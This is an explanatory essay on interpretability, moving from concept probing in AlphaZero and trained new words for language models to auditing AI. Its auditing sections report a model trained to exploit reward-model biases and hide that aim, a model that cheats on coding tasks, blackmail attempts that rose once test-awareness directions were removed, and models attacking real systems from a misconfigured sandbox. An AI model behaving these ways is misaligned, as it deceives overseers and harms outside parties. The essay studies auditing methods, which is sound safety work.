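The chess program AlphaZero learned to play without training on human games. If its network represents concepts that chess players use, it did not copy them from people. It also plays better than any human, so it may have learned concepts that even the best players lack. Researchers first looked for familiar concepts in the program, then for unfamiliar ones, which they tried to teach to grandmasters.

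### Familiar concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to test the network for human concepts. They defined each concept by a formula that gives every position a number. "Bishop pair", for instance, is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such formulas and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that already had formulas for ideas such as king safety. They then trained separate probes for every layer and many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions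 from human games.

Many human concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 of its million training steps, and then became much easier. A longer version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes in the middle layers explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. So a network can learn something close to many human concepts without human data, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear goal.

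But two of Stockfish's formulas, for threats and for the value of the pieces, later became harder to predict as AlphaZero grew stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline across the layers of another strong chess network. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe this as a drift towards alien representations. McGrath and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations for such declines. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

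McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest from the real score. In all 12 where the estimate favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to allow for the capture. The probe was meant to find a human concept, but it found a slightly different one that suits AlphaZero better.

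These results are correlations, and interventions are difficult in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

### Searching without examples

A probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can collect for an unknown concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses AlphaZero's search instead. From any position, the search selects one continuation and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, positions in the selected continuation should score higher on that concept than positions in a rejected one.

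Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for a vector v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible, while meeting the condition

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

Keeping the sum small favours vectors that use few neurons. A vector of zeros would meet every condition as written, so a working version must require a minimum difference between the two scores.

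Suppose the layer has three neurons and the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. After one move, the activation is (4, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 1) in the rejected one. After two moves, the activations are (5, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives scores of 2 against 1 after one move and 2.5 against 1.5 after two, so it meets both conditions. The vector (0, −1, −1) also meets them, but its absolute values sum to 2 and those of the first vector sum to 0.5, so the method chooses the first.

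Sometimes AlphaZero chooses a line because that line avoids something, such as losing a piece. In those cases, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off a move or two later. These extra conditions make it less likely that the vector is noise or a mixture of several concepts.

The researchers chose starting positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that explain these disagreements probably emerged late in training and are more likely to be advanced.

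### Useful and new

The search produced many vectors, including some for well-known concepts and some that applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues first filtered for those that could help a weaker player. For each vector, they collected other positions in which the preferred line met the same conditions. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining vectors, they trained this "student" to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others.

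As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more, and brief training on a small set of these positions matched 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, these students also improved more than the control students on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the positions being instructive in general rather than from the particular concept.

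The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied along 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, even though the raw positions were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions taken from each set of games. The novelty score is

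(squared error with human-game directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero-game directions)

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the method may use one direction from each set. If the direction from the human games is (1, 0, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0, 0) and the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 0, 1), the error is 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the vector fits AlphaZero's games better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

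Because this score compares games, a high value is only indirect evidence that people lack the concept. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely play it, because it is risky against a human opponent or because suitable positions seldom arise.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. In the first round, the grandmasters looked for the best move without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the last round they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were not labeled by concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

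All four scored higher after studying the examples, rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

With so few puzzles, a single answer changes a grandmaster's score by six to eight percentage points. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck very unlikely to explain the gain. But if each concept counts as one observation, the numbers of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is fair evidence of an improvement but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

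The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only that a strange-looking move was often the answer. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves. A better test would be to show each grandmaster examples of only half the concepts and compare the results for the two halves.

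Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but it can't show that they learned these 13 concepts.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, which would otherwise have lost the game. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

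Chess players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. The new idea was to combine the two in such a position. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, but admit it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

### The case for new words

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that argues for such terms. She, Hewitt and their colleagues treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and models that have different concepts. Chess players have words such as "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once, and "pin", for an attack on a piece shielding another. Without these words, they would have to describe the same patterns at length in every conversation. Hewitt and colleagues expect that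 people will need a similar vocabulary to discuss what models have learned.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a table, because it would almost never be useful, while a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. They see the same two extremes in AI research. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, but the statement that AlphaZero will sacrifice pieces for a better position is too vague to predict its moves. A good word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would be more specific than that statement but less detailed than the full list.

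They also argue that familiar names encourage confirmation bias, which is why they wanted a separate name for what the "sentiment neuron" detects. This is a sensible precaution, but to find out where the model's concept differs from the human one, researchers still have to test the neuron on cases where the two might diverge, such as sarcasm or a polite complaint.

### Training a word

Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to add a word to a language model. A model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a new token, use it in ordinary prompts, and train only its embedding, so the model works exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

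Each training example has a prompt x that includes the new word, an answer y⁺ that shows the intended concept, and an answer y⁻ that does not. If E is the word's embedding, training looks for the E that minimises

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ than y⁻. The word's meaning is whatever makes the model prefer the first kind of answer. As with TCAV, it therefore depends on the examples.

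In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never met these limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

The second word was used to request variety. Hewitt and colleagues tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 attempts. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chance of success.

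Both words communicate human concepts to a model. A third experiment tried the opposite direction by training a word on the answers that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" this word, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". One request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word produced a refusal on safety grounds, and Gemma did tend to rate refusals poorly. But researchers could have learned about that tendency from the ratings alone.

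### Asking the model what its word means

In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and also asked the model to explain its new words. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its normal answers to the training examples. The word for long answers had the weakest effect, at 36%.

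The model had never seen a description of these words, but could often describe them. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, although the new word's embedding had started as a copy of the embedding for "single". A model can invent such explanations, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues checked them by replacing the new word in a prompt with its description, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Descriptions that another model had compiled from answers to 12 questions moved behaviour 83% of the way, nearly as far as the words themselves.

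A description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, which means it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters, which would make almost any answer wrong whatever the new word meant.

When asked for synonyms of the single-sentence word, the model suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have similar effects on models even though people see no relation between them. The concept here is brevity, which people already know. Only its link to "lack" is strange, and people can learn that quickly.

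### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without any help. They predict that superhuman models will widen the gap, and add that models will probably always be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which people can't reason about. AlphaZero offers modest support for the prediction, since its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats increasingly well at first, then less well as it got stronger. But unlike a language model, AlphaZero had no human data to keep it close to human concepts.

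A second objection is that existing words are enough, even if some concepts need long descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse. English speakers can easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be awkward if they had to describe a house every time. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the later study weakens the stronger claim that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. In that study, ordinary English descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words, although people already had all seven concepts.

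Others would prefer a complete map of a model's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is practical for large models, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without really understanding it. However, a trained word can change what a model does without showing which parts of the network produce the change. To find those parts, researchers would still need something like a map, which they could label with new words.

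### Control without understanding

A more serious problem is that people can control a model with a word they don't understand. Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as a success if it communicates something useful, and their main example is control. By that standard, a word succeeds if typing it produces the intended result, even if the person typing it doesn't know what it means to the model.

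In a later experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The definition is precise, but a reader can't easily tell which of two answers meets it. When a prompt contained the new word, 67% of the model's answers met the definition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Users could therefore usually get such answers by including the word, even though they couldn't easily recognise them.

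In the published figures, about 63% of these answers also counted as short. When the prompt also asked for more numbers, only 4% were short, and the share that Gemini rated more probable fell to 24%. Much of the word's effect may therefore have come from brevity, which a user who only typed the word would have no reason to suspect, but the request for numbers could have interfered in other ways.

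Researchers could test whether people understand a word by asking them to pick out new answers that fit it or to write their own. The chess study came closer to this, because the grandmasters had to find the moves themselves, but it gave them no words for the concepts. A follow-up could give some players a name for each concept and compare them with players who see only the puzzles.

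## What does the choice mean for auditing advanced AI?

An audit checks a model for dangerous or hidden behaviour, goals or knowledge. Sometimes the auditor knows what to look for, such as signs that a user has harmful intent, and sometimes the auditor only suspects that something may be wrong. Supervised concept methods have done well when the target is known, but they can't search for a danger that nobody has thought of.

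### When the auditor knows the target

In 2025 three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on known targets, and the simpler methods generally won.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe used the whole activation of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe used only the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If features correspond to concepts, the SAE probe should need less data and pick up fewer irrelevant patterns. The researchers therefore made the tasks harder by using few examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no", wrong labels, or test inputs unlike the training ones.

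Most of these comparisons simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes gave no average advantage in the harder conditions either.

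A feature's label can mislead an auditor. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

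Several apparent advantages of SAEs also disappeared on closer inspection. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, for example, an SAE feature revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then found that an ordinary probe could also point to this difference, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that the improvements kept vanishing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

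In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. For each concept, it paired 72 ordinary answers with 72 that another language model had written to express the concept. One of the best detectors was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation for the ordinary answers from the average for the answers expressing the concept, and uses the difference as a direction. In the three-neuron classifier, if striped photos average (4, 1, 3) and plain ones average (1, 4, 0), the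 direction is (3, −3, 3). For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the list of concepts came from the labels of SAE features.

Poor labels may explain part of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs could steer models almost as well as LoRA, an efficient way of retraining a model, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. This partly restores the case for using SAEs to steer models, but an auditor can only supervise the selection for a concept they already know.

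Researchers disagree about how to interpret the losses. Samuel Marks, who works on audits at Anthropic, argued in an online exchange that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, so the comparisons are weak evidence of whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, thought the gap was too large to dismiss. He suggested that either harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs had failed to find it.

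Another participant in the discussion imagined that the model uses a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition. A probe trained on the benchmark would then outscore the SAE feature on that benchmark, although the feature would describe the model more accurately. An auditor needs the human definition to block dangerous requests, but the model's own concept may be better for predicting which requests the model will refuse. The participant suggested using such predictions to test SAEs.

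### When the target is unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that the negative results all come from tasks in which a person supplies the concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage in these tasks because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and because many other methods can detect or steer a concept that someone has already specified. Few methods can list candidate concepts when nobody has specified one.

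Peng and colleagues give the example of a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on the headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses held up in statistical tests more often than those from other methods. An auditor could similarly look for whatever affects a hiring model's decisions, including things nobody had thought to test. Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in a search. A feature that misses half the cases it should detect is a poor alarm, but it may still suggest a hypothesis that the auditor can test in other ways.

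This is a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration, though the DeepMind researchers questioned whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that don't look inside the model. Peng and colleagues' method also finds only those concepts nobody had thought of that a language model can describe, because in practice they define a concept by a description in ordinary language.

Researchers have already used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into paragraphs, to find an unexpected problem in a real model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations and saw that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. They guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left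 the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the guess independently of the tool. Without the explanations, they would have had little reason to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian.

### A model with a hidden objective

To test auditing methods, researchers need a model with a secret that they know and the auditors don't. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional research paper on reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the fictional paper, all reward models make the same 52 mistakes, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to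 exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. Its odd habits therefore all came from a single hidden aim, to please reward models.

Four teams looked for the cause without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by using SAEs, talking to the model and searching the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

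It is unclear how much of this success required looking inside the model. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that did not. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the documents. Such a search would not help if a model's bad behaviour came from very rare examples, or from no particular examples.

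Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 under harder conditions. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text without the invented documents, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. An audit succeeded if the final report established that the model knew its habits exploited known mistakes in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA and no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

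In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read explanations of the model's activations, and found one that mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for why the model added it. The auditors could already see the chocolate, so finding the reason was more useful.

Even so, at least 85% of these audits failed, and the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The researchers had also trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the explanations named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might have to train the tool on several layers, which is expensive. When agents could search the invented documents but not the data from later training, they did well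 by searching alone, and the explanations didn't help further.

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, also gave a clue to this model's hidden objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 words just before the model answered, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't might have passed over them in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

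In a second test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it was about to answer ordinary coding requests. The same words had appeared earlier, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet trained to cheat. They are a useful warning sign, but they may show what a model has learned about rather than what it will do.

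Both models are unusually favourable tests for tools that produce words, because the researchers used English documents to create the behaviour they wanted auditors to find. The experiments show that such tools can sometimes reveal a human concept that a model conceals, but they can't show whether the tools would reveal a motive that developed without any human description.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

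A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another test, which checked whether Claude would damage files while programming, the explanations showed a suspicion of being tested in 16% of runs, although Claude never stated it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users who had allowed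 Anthropic to use their data.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed as expected. The explanations mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in real use. Such mentions became more frequent when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction for "this is a test", and less frequent when they pushed them away from it. The researchers also rewrote the questions in eleven evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request for help with a lab result. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

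These checks make it likely that the explanations track something about test awareness, but the percentages are arbitrary. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each run and counted the run if the explanation for any one token suggested test awareness, so reading more tokens would have raised the figures. In the blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model stated openly. The tool's explanations can also be guesses, so it might identify a benchmark from an activation even if the model under study had not done so.

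An intervention with the Jacobian lens showed that test awareness affected behaviour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran several versions of the blackmail scenario on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 altered runs, compared with none of 180 unaltered runs. If removing the directions had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

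The model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on detecting the test. Removing those directions may also have weakened its ability to reason about deception in general. Even so, an auditor who had seen only the 180 unaltered runs would have underestimated the risk.

"Aware of being tested" may also be too simple a description. Pierucci and colleagues discuss incidents from 2026 in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error let the models reach other organisations' real systems, and they attacked some. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that the environment was simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring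 what the model believed from its written reasoning. The model may have used a distinction that doesn't match the human one between real and simulated, but it may instead have misreported a familiar belief or reasoned badly. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that the incident involved a concept people lack.

### When the model's picture of the world doesn't translate

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a more general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might have enough information to determine that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the footage see nothing wrong.

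The owners want to train a reporter, an added part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows. They can train it only on cases where they believe they know the right answer. One possible reporter translates the system's knowledge into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth.

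More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owners label 10,000 recordings and a thief has fooled them in 20. A reporter that always gives the correct answer matches 99.8% of the labels, while one that predicts human beliefs matches all of them. Training would therefore favour the one that predicts human beliefs, even though it is wrong about the 20 recordings that fooled the owners.

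Translation is even harder if the system does not divide the world into the same things people do. It might predict the camera's pictures from the movements of tiny particles, without representing the diamond as an object. A researcher would then find no single direction for "the diamond is in the vault". Any rule the researcher used to connect particles to diamonds might work in ordinary cases but fail in an unusual theft.

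Probes have the same weakness as the reporter. A probe for deception learns from examples that people have labelled as deceptive, so it may learn to detect what people recognise as deception and miss deception that would have fooled the labellers. Marks thinks that overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the relevant part is a more important use of interpretability than finding unsuspected problems. In Marks's example, a model that says what it thinks is correct and one that says what the human thinks is correct behave identically on questions people can check.

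Features found without labels may avoid some human errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a small example in a collection of sentences that linguists had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label for about a quarter. On those sentences, one SAE feature matched the majority answer considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. This is encouraging, but the feature also came from a language model, so it may share the mistakes of the three that classified the sentences.

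Training a natural language autoencoder rewards explanations that help to rebuild the activation, and doesn't use human answers about what the model knows either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the explanations may be honest even when the model would not be. But this reward may be too weak to separate the two reporters. If the diamond is nearly always in the vault when the camera shows it, "the camera shows the diamond" and "the diamond is in the vault" will usually be equally useful for rebuilding the activation. The explanations also have to be in English, so if the system has no concept equivalent to "diamond", the tool can only produce the closest description it has learned.

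### Dangers that are not on the list

Auditors normally work from a list of risks, such as deception, power-seeking and deliberately doing badly on tests. Pierucci and colleagues argue that such a list may be incomplete in a way that is hard to notice. Their argument has four steps:

1. Auditors design tests for dangers that they can describe in advance.
2. What a model does depends on the distinctions it uses internally, which need not match the auditors' categories.
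3. Some of those distinctions may strongly influence the model's actions without fitting any category on the list.
4. In a situation the tests did not cover, such a distinction could lead to harmful behaviour that the tests gave no reason to expect.

A model could therefore pass every test on the list and still be dangerous.

The opening claim is true of most safety tests, though agents that explore a model freely, as in the hidden-objective audit, depend less on a list. There is also good evidence that a model's distinctions can differ from human ones. For example, the classifiers learned from changes to photos that people can't see. A model's behaviour can also fit a human category that the model doesn't use. We might say that an agent that keeps avoiding shutdown is protecting itself, but the relevant pattern inside the model might combine whether a supervisor is present, which tools are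 available and how many tasks are unfinished.

The weakest step is the claim that unlisted distinctions strongly influence actions. Pierucci and colleagues present no real example of a dangerous one, but they suggest how such distinctions might arise when developers train several AI agents to work together. Training rewards messages that help the other agents, whether or not people can understand them. In an earlier study by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that began by communicating in human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing a task. The agents' internal distinctions might drift similarly, but this remains a hypothesis.

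The danger goes unnoticed only if tests also miss the harmful behaviour. A test can reveal bad behaviour without identifying its cause, so if an unfamiliar motive often led a model to delete files, a test for deleted files would reveal the deletions. The argument therefore matters most for behaviour that is rare, depends on unusual conditions or stops when the model detects a test. It shows that a list can miss a danger, but not how likely this is.

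An audit has to estimate the risk of harm before it happens. Harm arguably always ends in something people can describe, such as a death, a theft or a failed power supply, so auditors could define the outcomes they want to prevent and watch for those without needing new concepts. This is a good reason to think we could say what an AI system did wrong, but it is less helpful for predicting harm. Knowing that a power failure would be bad doesn't tell an auditor which internal pattern might lead to one. Auditors may also be unable to see an outcome they would easily understand, as when the thief puts a picture in front of the camera to hide that the diamond is gone.

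Another reply is that auditors can monitor a representation without understanding it, just as researchers can locate one before they can say what it means. People already use many warning signs that they don't fully understand. If an unlabelled feature had been highly active before each of a model's harmful actions, it would be sensible to stop the model whenever the feature became active again.

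This works best after harm has occurred, or after a test has produced it, because otherwise the auditor has no reason to choose one unlabelled feature over another. Watching for anything unusual would produce too many false alarms. If an auditor watches 1,000 features, and each is unusually active in 1 of 10,000 harmless conversations, independently of the others, about 10% of harmless conversations will set off an alarm.

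An unlabelled monitor may also fail without warning, because a label helps people think of ways to test it. For example, someone who knows that feature 122,774 is supposed to detect living rooms can think of checking whether it still works in French. Without the label, they would have no reason to try French before anything else.

### What a clean result means

If a probe finds no sign of harmful intent, an auditor can say that the model's activations did not resemble the labelled examples of it, on the inputs and at the layers tested. With a good set of new test cases, the auditor can also estimate how often the probe misses examples of the same kind. For a well-understood risk, this may be the most useful thing an auditor can report. Neither finding covers kinds of harmful intent that the labellers would not have recognised.

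After searching through SAE features, an auditor can say that none of the inspected features appeared dangerous, judging by their labels and any interventions. But the SAE may have missed a rare concept or split it among several harmless-looking features, and some labels may be wrong. The auditor should therefore report how many features had no reliable label and whether any of those affected the model's behaviour. Otherwise, readers may take "we found nothing dangerous" to mean that the auditor understood every feature.

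Behavioural tests can show that a model did not misbehave in a given number of trials. The result is better evidence about real use if the model could not tell that it was being tested. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens can help check this, but finding no suspicious words in their output is weaker evidence than finding some. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the word-like representations that their lens detects.

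How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on how often the method detects real problems. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and a method detects it in 15% of audits of those models and never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance that a model has a hidden objective falls only from 10% to 8.6%. If the method had a 95% detection rate, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

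Repeating the weaker audit ten times would detect about 80% of hidden objectives, and ten clean results would reduce the chance of a hidden objective to about 2%, but only if the audits failed independently. Ten agents using the same tool on the same layer would probably miss many of the same things. The 15% detection rate also comes from a model whose objective people had written down in English. Nobody has measured the rate for objectives without such a description, so an auditor can't calculate how reassuring a clean result should be for them.
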